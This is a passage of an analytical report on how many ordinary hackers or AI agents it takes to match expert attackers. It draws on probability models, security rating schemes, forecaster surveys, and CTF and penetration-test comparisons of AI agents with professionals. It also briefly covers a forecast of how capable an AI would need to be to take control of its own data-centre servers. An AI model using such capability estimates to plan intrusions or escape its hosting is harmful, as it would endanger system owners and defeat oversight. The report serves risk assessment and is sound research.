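Seventeen more defences is a lot for an organisation to install and monitor, and Lohn acknowledges that each one may slow down work, annoy users or cost money. The defences also have to be independent. If one mistake by an administrator can disable five of them, the network has fewer layers than it appears to have.

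Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so a defence they have broken stays broken for them until the defender catches them. In the paper's example, 100,000 such attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed. Lohn calculates that the chance of any attacker getting through is less than 5%.

That figure is much too low because it assumes that every attacker fails 285 times, which is only the average. Some attackers would be lucky and fail far less often, and they are the most likely to get through unnoticed. If the number of failures varies and each failure has a 5% chance of being noticed, an attacker has a 51% chance of breaking each defence before being caught, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of breaking all 15. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five should succeed, so at least one breach is almost certain.

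Lohn's general conclusion still holds after the correction, since 22 defences instead of 15 would bring the risk back below 5%. But the example also shows why large numbers of weak attackers are dangerous. The luckiest attacker matters more than the average one, as long as catching one doesn't stop the rest.

### Work that agents can't divide

Even agents that never fail can't always finish sooner by working together, because some steps must wait for others. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of:

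1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that can't be divided limits how much extra agents can speed it up. If 5% of the work can't be divided, 100 agents are about 17 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than 20 times as fast. In an attack requiring 10,000 hours of work, the indivisible part would take 500 hours, or about three weeks, for agents working at human speed around the clock.

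Speed is a way around this limit. Agents that work five times as fast as people shorten the indivisible part to 100 hours, whereas adding more agents doesn't shorten it. Number and speed are interchangeable in the formula for attack calendar time, but not when part of the work is indivisible, so a few fast agents are more dangerous than many slow ones with the same total output.

Agents may also waste effort when the work is divisible, for instance by exploring the same dead ends. Economists who model research allow for this by assuming that N researchers produce as much as N^λ researchers would without duplication, where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert does as much in an hour as ten agents would without duplication. Matching the expert then takes 100 agents if λ is 0.5, and 22 if λ is 0.75. The right value for hacking is uncertain, and software agents with a shared record of what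 they have tried might duplicate less than people do. But for any λ below 1, larger groups get less done per agent.

### When a group can beat its best members

So far, a group of agents has at best made up for the weakness of its members. A well-known result in social science suggests that a group could do better. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the best individuals.

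Their experiment was a computer simulation of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a rule made of three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11, which set how many places ahead it looked for a higher value. It moved whenever it found one and stopped when none of its three numbers led to an improvement. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had got stuck, and the group stopped only when no solver could improve on the current point. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, and groups of ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar rules and so got stuck in the same places.

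However, the random solvers were nearly as strong as the best ones. In one typical run, the best solver in the whole population scored 87.3 working alone, and the worst scored 84.3. The simulation shows that variety can outweigh a gap of a few points, but the gap between an ordinary technical person and a skilled hacker is very different.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that:

- a solver never makes a solution worse;
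- no solver always finds the best solution;
- wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver in the population can improve on the result; and
- a single solver is better than all the others.

The theorem states that some number of randomly drawn solvers will then outperform the same number of the best solvers from a larger draw. Because the same solver can be drawn many times, the best members of a large enough draw are all copies of the single best solver, and they all get stuck at the same points. A large enough random group contains enough different solvers to get past every such point.

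The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails, so the whole collection naturally does better than copies of the best. She also showed that the theorem is true only if every solution has a different value, and argued that randomness, which often helps in computing, explained the simulation's results better than diversity did. Ten copies of one algorithm, she wrote, "will paint the same wall ten times over", whereas ten people can divide up the painting of a house. Her objection to copies is especially relevant to AI agents.

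Later work has defended parts of the original result. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with groups of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), and the random group won 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They also reported that some deliberately diverse groups regularly beat random ones, which counts against Thompson's explanation. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) defends the same view.

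But Grim and colleagues found a more serious problem with replacing experts. Because the values in the simulation are random, how well a rule does on one circle doesn't predict how well it will do on the next. The "best" solvers were therefore lucky, whereas an expert does well on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar in value, so that skill could carry over between problems, groups of experts usually won. Hacking is more like this second version, since people who have found flaws in one system are usually better at finding them in the next. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study of group decisions, also notes that earlier research tended to find ability more important than diversity on difficult technical problems.

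Copies of one AI model don't meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem requires that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can improve on its solution. In the proof, the group of identical copies is the one that does worse. Language models do vary a little between runs, so they are less rigid than Hong and Page's rules, and an attacker could mix several models with different tools. But the theorem compares members of one population with one another. It doesn't show that ordinary agents can beat an expert from outside that population, and its assumptions fail if none of the agents can get past some step. This last point is the 2023 report's condition about capability leaps in another form.

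### What these effects do to the bound

Shared blind spots, the need to start over, duplicated effort and work that can't be divided make the real attack slower than the 2023 report estimates, or prevent it. The estimate is therefore still a valid lower bound on how long the attack takes, though not a tight one.

Detection loosens the bound by making weak agents less likely to succeed, but a defender could wrongly assume that it also gives them much more time to respond to a successful attack. In the ten-step attack, the agents rarely succeed if half of their failures are noticed. Their successful operations take about 12 steps of work, compared with about 10 for the expert's, because operations with many failures were probably caught.

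The bound would be false if a diverse group outperformed experts. Hong and Page's result makes this conceivable, but their conditions are very different from those of many copies of an agent working on a hard technical problem.

The bound could more plausibly fail through luck. Suppose that experts looking for a way into a network find a quick route within an hour one time in ten, and otherwise spend 1,000 hours on a slow one. An analyst who studied past attacks would put the average workload at about 900 hours and estimate that a hundred agents working at human speed need at least nine hours. But if each agent has a 1% chance of finding the quick route in its first hour, and their attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it within that hour. If one does, the attack is nine times faster than the supposed worst case, even though every agent is much worse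 than an expert. The estimate fails because the average workload consists mostly of hours that a large group trying many routes at once would not have to spend.

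## Expert judgement: rating schemes, surveys and risk models

Probability theory shows how an exchange rate behaves, but someone still has to judge how far apart ordinary and expert hackers are in skill. Security specialists have assigned values to skill for purposes such as certifying products and ranking attackers, and a few forecasters have recently done so for AI. Hardly any of these figures are measurements, but they show how people who know the field expect time, skill and the number of attackers to trade off against one another.

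### Points for time and points for skill

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. Testing laboratories follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), also published as ISO/IEC 18045. An evaluator who finds a possible attack rates how demanding it is by awarding points for the time it takes and for the expertise, knowledge, access and equipment the attacker needs. The total places the attack in one of five categories, which FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, lists as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

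Because the points are added, more time can make up for less skill. In version 3.1 of the method, which preceded the 2022 edition, a layman scores 0 for expertise, a proficient attacker 3 and an expert 6. An attack that takes up to a week scores 1 for time, and the score rises to 4 for a month, 7 for two months, 10 for three and 13 for four. If the other three factors are equal, the attacks in each row of this table have the same total:

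| Expert | Proficient attacker | Layman | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 month | 2 months | 7 |
| 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 10 |
| 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 13 |

The table implies an exchange rate between a layman and an expert of almost 9 for a week of expert work, 3 for a month and 2 for two months. The rate falls because expertise is worth the same six points however long the attack takes. It would be odd if skill mattered less in longer attacks, so the pattern probably comes from the scheme's arithmetic, not from anything its designers knew about hackers.

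Equal totals mean that a laboratory certifying a product counts two different attacks as equally demanding, such as one that needs an expert for a week and one that needs a layman for two months. They don't mean that a layman could carry out the expert's attack in two months. If an attack can't succeed without an expert, the evaluator has to rate it as an expert's attack.

In version 3.1, an attack that needs several proficient people scores 3 for expertise, the same as an attack that needs one. The score of 8 for "multiple experts" applies only when different steps need experts in different fields. Adding people with the same skill therefore doesn't raise the score, and can lower it by shortening the attack. If 17 laymen could share a layman's four-month attack and finish it in a week, its score for time would drop from 13 to 1. An evaluator would then rate the attack as easier, although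 it takes just as many hours of work.

This resembles the 2023 report's assumption that an attacker can always find more workers. Ignoring the cost of extra workers overstates what an attacker can do if they have to recruit and pay people, but it is more realistic for an attacker who can copy software.

The point values are conventions, and other evaluators have changed them. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, notes that the rating method for smartcards draws heavily on the same part of the Common Criteria manual but uses different tables and values. An exchange rate taken from one table would therefore differ from one taken from the other.

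*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen et al., 2006) estimates how long an attacker will need to break into one component of a system, given the component's known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill. The attacker may already have an exploit for one of those vulnerabilities, may know of a vulnerability but have no exploit for it, or may have to find or wait for a new vulnerability. A more skilled attacker has more exploits and can use more of the vulnerabilities, so is more likely to get in by the quickest of these routes.

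In this model, skill affects both which task the attacker has to do and how long it takes, so the number of novices needed to match one expert must depend on the target. Against a neglected machine, a novice with a ready-made exploit may be almost as fast as an expert. Against a well-maintained one, the expert may be able to get in when the novice can't. The model doesn't include the number of attackers as an input, so it can't be used to tell whether ten novices would do any better than one.

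### Attackers as bundles of resources

RAND, an American research institute, ranked attackers by what they can bring to an operation. Its five levels of operational capacity come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, summarise them as follows:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
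|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
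| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Across RAND's five levels, the number of people rises from one to 1,000, but budget, infrastructure and knowledge rise too. A thousand hobbyists with $1,000 each would match the head count of a top state operation, but they would have a thousandth of its budget and lack its infrastructure and knowledge. The levels therefore don't show how many OC1 attackers would equal an OC3 group, because such a crowd wouldn't fit any of them.

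Copying an AI agent provides more labour, available around the clock, but not servers, money, a government's protection or a spy inside the target. An operator who already has these things gains much more from a thousand agents than a hobbyist does.

The levels also provide a rough check on the 2023 report's workload of 10,000 hours. Ten people working 40 hours a week would finish it in 25 weeks, which puts it at OC3. The report was meant to model state-linked groups, and an OC4 group of 100 people working for a year would supply about 200,000 hours. This suggests that 10,000 hours is suitably low for a worst case, although RAND describes what such groups have available, not what a particular attack needs.

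### From a team of five to 250 hackers

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, came with several supporting forecasts. One of them, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), includes an explicit conversion between AI systems and teams of hackers.

Dean begins with a measure called the hacking horizon. If an AI system has a horizon of five hours, it can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take five top professionals five hours, and it can do so at no greater cost. The forecast gives the leading American company's best system a horizon of 400 hours in August 2027. Dean converts this into working hours and then into "top-hacker-equivalents", the size of the expert team that the system could replace:

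5 people × 400 hours = 2,000 hours
2,000 / 8 hours = 250 hackers for a day
2,000 / 200 hours = 10 hackers for 200 hours

(Dean calls 200 hours a work week in one place and a month in another. It is five weeks of ordinary full-time work.)

This reverses the 2023 report's arithmetic, with one AI system standing in for many experts. Both calculations assume that an hour of work contributes the same amount however many people share the task. That is hard to believe for 250 people working a single day. If just 1% of the 2,000 hours had to be done in sequence, that part would take 20 hours, which no team could fit into an eight-hour day.

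Dean recognised that the best hackers would join a team first, so each new member would be weaker than the last, and that a small team has more time to work through steps in order. But a large team can do many things at once and include more specialists. Dean was unsure how to model these effects and assumed that they roughly cancel out. There is no evidence for or against that assumption. If large teams are inefficient, the AI system is worth more than 250 hackers for a day, and if specialists are very valuable, it is worth fewer.

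Another weakness of the conversion is that the hacking horizon requires success on half of the tasks, while the definition of top-hacker-equivalents requires 95%. Dean describes no adjustment for the difference. Repeated attempts could close the gap only if the system had some chance at nearly every task. If it had a 50% chance at each, five attempts would raise its success rate to about 97%, though at up to five times the cost. The figure of 250 is therefore a rough illustration of scale, and Dean presents the calculation with similar caution.

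Dean made a more useful judgement about how puzzles differ from real attacks. Dean based the early part of the forecast on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that took the fastest human teams between two minutes and 25 hours to solve. Dean reasoned that a team would have to try about five equally long approaches to an average real task before one worked. An AI system that can solve every 25-hour puzzle therefore gets a hacking horizon of only five hours, though the factor of five is a guess.

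Dean also drew on a poll in which ten participants in a January 2025 AI security session estimated how long a horizon an AI system would need to take control of the servers it was running on, in a data centre built to withstand OC4 attackers. Dean read their answers as roughly a year, or 3,000 hours. For a five-person team, that is 15,000 hours of work, close to the 2023 report's 10,000. The agreement may be a coincidence, since ten people are a small sample and an AI system that starts inside the building has an advantage over one that has to break in.

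### When quantity and quality multiply

The researchers behind SaferAI's nine risk models didn't try to convert ordinary attackers into experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated separately how AI affects four factors, which together determine the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

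In a formula like this, more attempts can fully make up for less skill. A hundred attackers who each make ten attempts a year with a 1% chance of success will succeed ten times a year on average. Ten attackers who each make two attempts a year with a 50% chance will also average ten successes. If every victim suffers the same damage, the total harm is the same in both cases, and one strong attempt is equivalent to 50 weak ones.

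This reasoning doesn't apply to the 2023 report's attack on one chosen target. Murray and colleagues gave each required step of an attack its own probability, so if any step is impossible, the product of those probabilities is zero, however many attempts there are.

To find out how much AI changes these factors, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate them for one of the nine scenarios. They told the experts how well an AI system performed on Cybench and another benchmark, and the experts judged what attackers could do with a system of that ability. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then gave a second set, revising their views if the arguments had changed them. This procedure is known as a Delphi study. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models in place of experts.

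The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities. Some of this is inevitable, because a probability can't exceed 100% while a number of attempts has no upper limit. But it means the experts agreed least on the factors through which a large number of ordinary agents would do harm. Their estimates also diverged further as the benchmark tasks became harder, which is where evidence about future systems would be most valuable. The language models were more confident than the people and usually predicted smaller increases in the number of attackers and attempts.

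In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time already increased the modelled expected harm. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues concluded that AI contributes to both the quantity and the quality of attacks, but they advised against using their exact numbers to make decisions. An analyst can use the structure of the models to see whether a claim about many weak agents concerns the number of attempts or the chance that any of them will succeed.

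### A step that ordinary hackers may not be able to take

The 2023 report's argument holds only if there is no leap in capability between ordinary people and skilled hackers. Halstead and Righetti, of the policy research organisation GovAI, studied one area of hacking where there may be such a leap, worms that destroy or encrypt data on a large number of computers. They estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

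They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is developing what they call an elite exploit. The exploit must work remotely without the victim doing anything, give the attacker at least administrator control, and work against software on more than 10 million systems.

In partnership with the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people who have done very well in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in July and August 2025, and 13 superforecasters and four experts in a second round that winter. One question in the second round was how likely various attackers were to be able to develop an elite exploit within a year, without any further progress in AI. The medians were:

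| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 state-level hackers | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| 1,000 state-level hackers | 95% | 94% | 95% |

From these answers we can calculate how many individuals would match a team. If each professional hacker working alone has an independent 0.5% chance of success, as the superforecasters' median suggests, then 58 of them have a 25% chance that at least one succeeds, the same as the team of ten. With Halstead and Righetti's own figures, the number is 62. Matching the state-level team of 100 takes 241 individuals on the superforecasters' figures and 401 on the researchers' figures. On the experts' figures, no number is enough, because their median for an individual is zero.

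The modest exchange rate of about six individuals for each member of an experienced team probably rests on a misreading of the survey. Halstead and Righetti assumed that all attackers of one type have the same ability, so a figure of 0.5% reflects doubt about whether professionals working alone can do this at all. If they can't, 58 of them will fail just as one would, and so will any larger number, which is the problem of shared blind spots again.

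Some evidence bears on which reading is right. The survey's respondents put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If 0.5% of them could develop an elite exploit in a year, 50 to 500 people could do so. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for these exploits, and Halstead and Righetti argue that the price would collapse if so many people could supply them. The exploits known to have been used since 2020 came from the United States and its allies, from companies that sell spyware to governments, and from one individual, the prize-winning hacker Orange Tsai. This work normally takes a team, and although he is an exception, he is still an expert.

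In 2016, Google's security researchers ran something close to a direct test. For six months, they offered a first prize of $200,000 to anyone who could break into certain Android phones knowing only the phone number and email address. They received no viable entries. The contest was open to large numbers of people, so it was a fair trial of many separate attempts, although a hacker with such an exploit could probably have sold it for more elsewhere.

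This evidence counts against the idea that a crowd of unconnected individuals can take this step, but it is weaker evidence about a crowd of AI agents. An operator could assign a thousand agents to look for an elite exploit and have them share everything they learn. Most hackers never spend a year on such a search, and nobody has organised a thousand ordinary people to do it this way.

### The gap depends on the defences and on what leaks

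The history of worms shows that the number of average attackers needed to replace one expert can change even when the attackers' abilities stay the same. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that spread to very large numbers of computers. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks. Halstead and Righetti attribute the later decline to better email filters and regular security updates. In the data they used, WannaCry and NotPetya were the only major worms after 2009, and both came from states, so a task that one amateur could once do had become too hard for any number of amateurs.

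It became easier again for a short time in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. WannaCry and NotPetya both used them and appeared within about two months. The agency's analysts had reportedly spent almost a year on the most important exploit, EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti's middle assumption is that three people worked on it, for a total of 36 months of labour. Their middle estimate for the rest of WannaCry is 12 months of labour.

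An analyst who had counted the whole job would have estimated 48 months of labour. After the leak, it took 12. The attackers didn't need to develop an elite exploit, so their inability to do so gave no protection. A worst-case estimate based on the original figure would then have been a valid bound only for attackers who needed at least four hours to do an expert's hour of work.

Yet amateurs didn't release a wave of worms after the leak. There were far more individual hackers than states, and some of them would presumably have been willing to cause damage. Halstead and Righetti infer that the remaining work was still difficult for most people in the few months before organisations had updated their systems. Even the North Korean programmers who made WannaCry left many errors in it. The survey's respondents agreed that the remaining work was easier than developing the exploit, but disagreed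 about how much easier. The median expert gave a team of ten experienced hackers a 5% chance of managing it within a year, and the median superforecaster gave them 50%.

A jump in AI ability may affect more than one step of an attack. If AI could write elite exploits but do nothing else, ordinary attackers might still fail. Halstead and Righetti think such a narrow ability is unlikely, because writing exploits and writing worms both depend on general programming ability.

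### If AI removed the obstacle

The survey also asked about a scenario in which the leap had disappeared. In it, a study finds that access to a leading AI system enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. Respondents had to assume that anyone could download the system and that it had no safeguards.

A quarter of 10,000 to 100,000 people is 2,500 to 25,000. The median expert thought this would raise the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 to 41%, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, a threefold increase. Respondents said that there are many such hackers and that they show less restraint than states, which have reasons to avoid damaging their allies or themselves.

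The respondents therefore expected numbers to matter a great deal, but only once individuals could take the hardest step. This supports the condition the 2023 report attached to its argument.

The dollar estimates are less reliable. In the scenario, the median expert's estimate of the annual damage from all such worms rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti considered the starting figures implausible because they were about ten times higher than would be expected from past worms. The sample was also small and unrepresentative. The researchers had recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. The second round had four experts, so one person's change of mind could move the median considerably. Some experts gave a state-level team of 100 a 1–5% chance of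 developing an elite exploit, and others gave it more than 50%.

### What happened after the forecasts

In the first round of the survey, respondents predicted when AI would give ordinary professionals this ability, and within a year their dates looked too late. The median expert chose 2031 according to the report's summary, or 2032 according to its main text, and the median superforecaster chose 2029 or 2030.

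In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for a group of flaws in the Firefox browser. It produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which the company previewed in April, produced one 181 times. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had found an exploit for FreeBSD, an operating system used on some servers, that met every condition for an elite exploit except the number of systems affected. Halstead and Righetti now call their respondents' dates conservative, and think it is hard to rule out that a freely available version of Mythos without safeguards would bring about the scenario.

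They don't claim that it has happened. The results came from the company that made the model and were obtained by experts with very large computing budgets, whereas the scenario concerns moderately skilled people working alone.

Dean's forecast is harder to check. It puts the best system's hacking horizon at 50 minutes at the end of 2025 and five hours at the end of 2026, and the larger figures are all for 2027. Measuring a horizon by Dean's definition would require teams of five top hackers to attempt a representative set of real tasks, so that researchers could compare times and costs. The Mythos results suggest that five hours may be too low for writing exploits, since a top team would probably need longer to develop something like the FreeBSD exploit. They are much weaker evidence about whole intrusions, in which an agent must also avoid detection and work out what is worth stealing.

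This unevenness is a problem for any estimate that, like the 2023 report's, assumes AI agents have the same profile of skills as humans. The survey's respondents judged that ordinary humans can't develop elite exploits, but an AI system might be better than nearly every expert at developing them and mediocre at most of the attack. The exchange rate for exploit development would then be below 1, which could make the bound false.

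## Human tests: how far experts outperform others, and where agents rank among them

The most direct way to measure an exchange rate is to time an expert and an ordinary person on the same task. This fails if the ordinary person never finishes, and it would be very expensive for a task as long as a real intrusion. Researchers have instead timed contestants on puzzles, compared programmers on small repairs, counted the flaws people found in real software and ranked AI agents against professionals.

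### Who counts as an expert

In March 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, let AI agents enter two capture-the-flag contests alongside human teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered for the first contest, which had 20 challenges and lasted 48 hours. Palisade had chosen challenges expecting an agent to solve about half of them, but four of the seven agents solved 19, and the best agent came 20th. The fastest human teams kept up with the agents. When asked how, their players said that years of experience had made them familiar with the standard techniques.

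The second contest was larger and more varied, with 8,129 registered teams and 62 challenges. The best agent solved 20 challenges and came 859th, which put it in roughly the top 10% of registered teams but only the top 21% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge. Palisade's own three agents each solved only two to five, because about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its agents to do.

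To express these results in human time, Petrov and Volkov borrowed a method from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define an AI system's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes half of the time. Hack The Box, which supplied the challenges, records the median time participants take from first opening a challenge to submitting the answer. By this measure, the agents could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour.

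A time horizon depends on whose time the researchers use. Suppose a median team needs an hour for a certain kind of challenge and a top team needs 20 minutes. An agent that solves half of these challenges has a horizon of an hour when measured against the median team, but only 20 minutes against the top team. Dividing the first horizon by the second gives 3, which is the exchange rate between the two groups on those challenges.

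Petrov and Volkov recalculated the horizon several times, each time counting a different top percentage of human teams as experts. The estimates stayed at a similar order of magnitude, so the best teams were probably less than about ten times as fast as the wider field. It is less clear which people the main estimate refers to, because the text gives it for a median participant but the title of the accompanying chart refers to the top 1% of human teams.

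Solve times also include hours when contestants sleep or work on something else, and they aren't adjusted for the number of teammates helping. More importantly, only successful attempts have a time. If 40 teams out of 4,000 solve a hard challenge, the median time reflects a very good team, and the 3,960 failures don't affect it. Solve times therefore make the gap between experts and ordinary people look smaller than it is.

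Kwa and colleagues had a similar problem with the skilled professionals they hired to measure how long their tasks take. The professionals were paid for up to eight hours per task, yet they often failed the longer tasks more than half the time. The researchers' own method gave the professionals a horizon of only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move to tasks where they expected to earn more.

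A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half of the time on tasks that would take human experts about three hours. That length is three times Palisade's figure, but the tasks and the people were different, so we can't attribute the whole increase to better models.

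An agent's rank is even harder to interpret than its horizon, because it depends on who else entered. Anthropic entered its model Claude in several human contests in 2025. In the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, which attracts some of the best teams in the world, Claude solved no challenges. After the first hour of a contest for teams from large technology companies, it had solved 13 of the 30 challenges and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th out of about 180 teams.

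If this contest had ended after an hour, Claude would have looked like an expert. It made very little progress in the later hours, while many human teams kept advancing. No single value of X fits both periods, and an attack that takes months would presumably be more like the later one.

### Skill and familiarity

Kwa and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons of how long different people take to do the same work. They collected several real problems from one of METR's software projects and recorded how long the project's maintainers took to fix them. They then gave some of the problems to outside contractors from the same pool of skilled professionals. A maintainer scored each solution from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the project could use it unchanged.

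| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |

METR summarises this as a 5- to 18-fold difference. The lowest ratio comes from a solution that still needed changes, so the contractor would have taken longer to match the maintainer's work. Across the four problems, the contractors took a total of 356 minutes and the maintainers 35, an overall exchange rate of about 10.

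The ratio measures familiarity with the project at least as much as skill. The maintainers knew the project, while the contractors had to find out what some of its tools were for. The maintainers weren't necessarily better programmers than the contractors, who were not ordinary people. The ratio also comes from only four problems.

Familiarity matters in hacking too, because an attacker who has just broken into a network knows much less about it than the people who run it. An expert intruder starts in the contractor's position, and reconnaissance is partly an attempt to learn what a maintainer would already know. Unless they shared what they learned, a thousand agents that arrived knowing nothing would each have to learn the network from scratch, while an expert who had studied it for a month would have done that work only once.

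The AI models that METR tested on these problems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. But the models struggled for a different reason than the contractors did, as they knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the project. The models failed in about 30 attempts to complete one problem that took a maintainer less than five minutes and required little more than adding simple comments to ten files.

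Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's approach with data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

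If Nguyen and Fithian's result also applies to hacking, agents would find an attack made up of 20-minute jobs much easier than one made up of five-hour jobs, even if both added up to the 2023 report's 10,000 hours. An analyst would need to know how the work divides into jobs before choosing an exchange rate.

### More searchers or better ones

Companies that want to find flaws in their software can hire a few experts or invite a crowd. In a bug-bounty programme, a company pays anyone who reports a genuine flaw. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for companies. The number of flaws found in a programme rose slightly faster than the number of researchers who took part:

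flaws found ∝ researchers^1.10

By this formula, a programme with ten times as many researchers finds almost 13 times as many flaws. In the economists' formula for duplicated effort, N^λ, λ would be 1.10, so larger crowds found more flaws per person. This seems to strongly support replacing experts with larger crowds.

However, Maillart and colleagues compared different programmes rather than adding researchers to the same one. Programmes that attract large crowds may pay better or have more software to search. The data also came from reward records, which probably omit people who searched and found nothing. If so, the formula describes successful researchers rather than average ones.

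Some researchers also found far more than others. Among the more productive ones, those who had found at least ten times as many flaws in a programme were about 43 times rarer. Even so, nobody found most of the flaws in a programme, and each further discovery became less likely for the person making it. (The study puts the most that one person found in a programme at about 40 in one place and 400 in another.)

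Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers are complements, because each has different skills and notices things that others miss. They contrast this with Uber's use of its programme to identify and hire the best researchers, which treats them as substitutes. If researchers are complements, a crowd may find many flaws that an expert would miss, yet still miss one that the expert would find. An attacker who can use any flaw therefore benefits from the crowd, but one who needs a particular flaw may still need the expert.

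The study doesn't give an exchange rate in hours, because it had no data on how long anyone searched. Its explanation also depends on the researchers differing from one another, which copies of one AI model may not do. But if an attacker can make the agents varied enough, a crowd of them might find a quick route that makes the bound false.

### Professionals and agents on the same network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested people and agents on a real network of about 8,000 machines in a university's computer science department. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Ten professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours. The agents started from the same kind of computer, and the researchers counted only their first ten hours.

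The researchers had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, for this kind of work. Its supervising model divides up the job, starts other agents to pursue each lead, and passes their findings to another component for checking. The researchers ran it in two configurations, one using only GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models. They awarded points for each flaw based on how serious it was and how difficult it was to find and exploit.

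| Rank out of 15 | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models ($59 an hour) | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 ($18.21 an hour) | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8 | Sixth-best professional | 4 | 100% | 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
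| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The more expensive configuration beat nine of the ten professionals, and the cheaper one beat five, though its lead over the fifth was only 0.2 points. Among the professionals, the best scored 4.4 times as much as the lowest and 1.9 times as much as the median. If points were proportional to useful work, these ratios would show how many weaker professionals it takes to match the best one. They are rough, because a person who worked twice as long wouldn't necessarily score twice as much, and the winner had done a lot of reconnaissance before the test formally began. The ranking also depends on the scoring, since the winner came fourth on seriousness alone.

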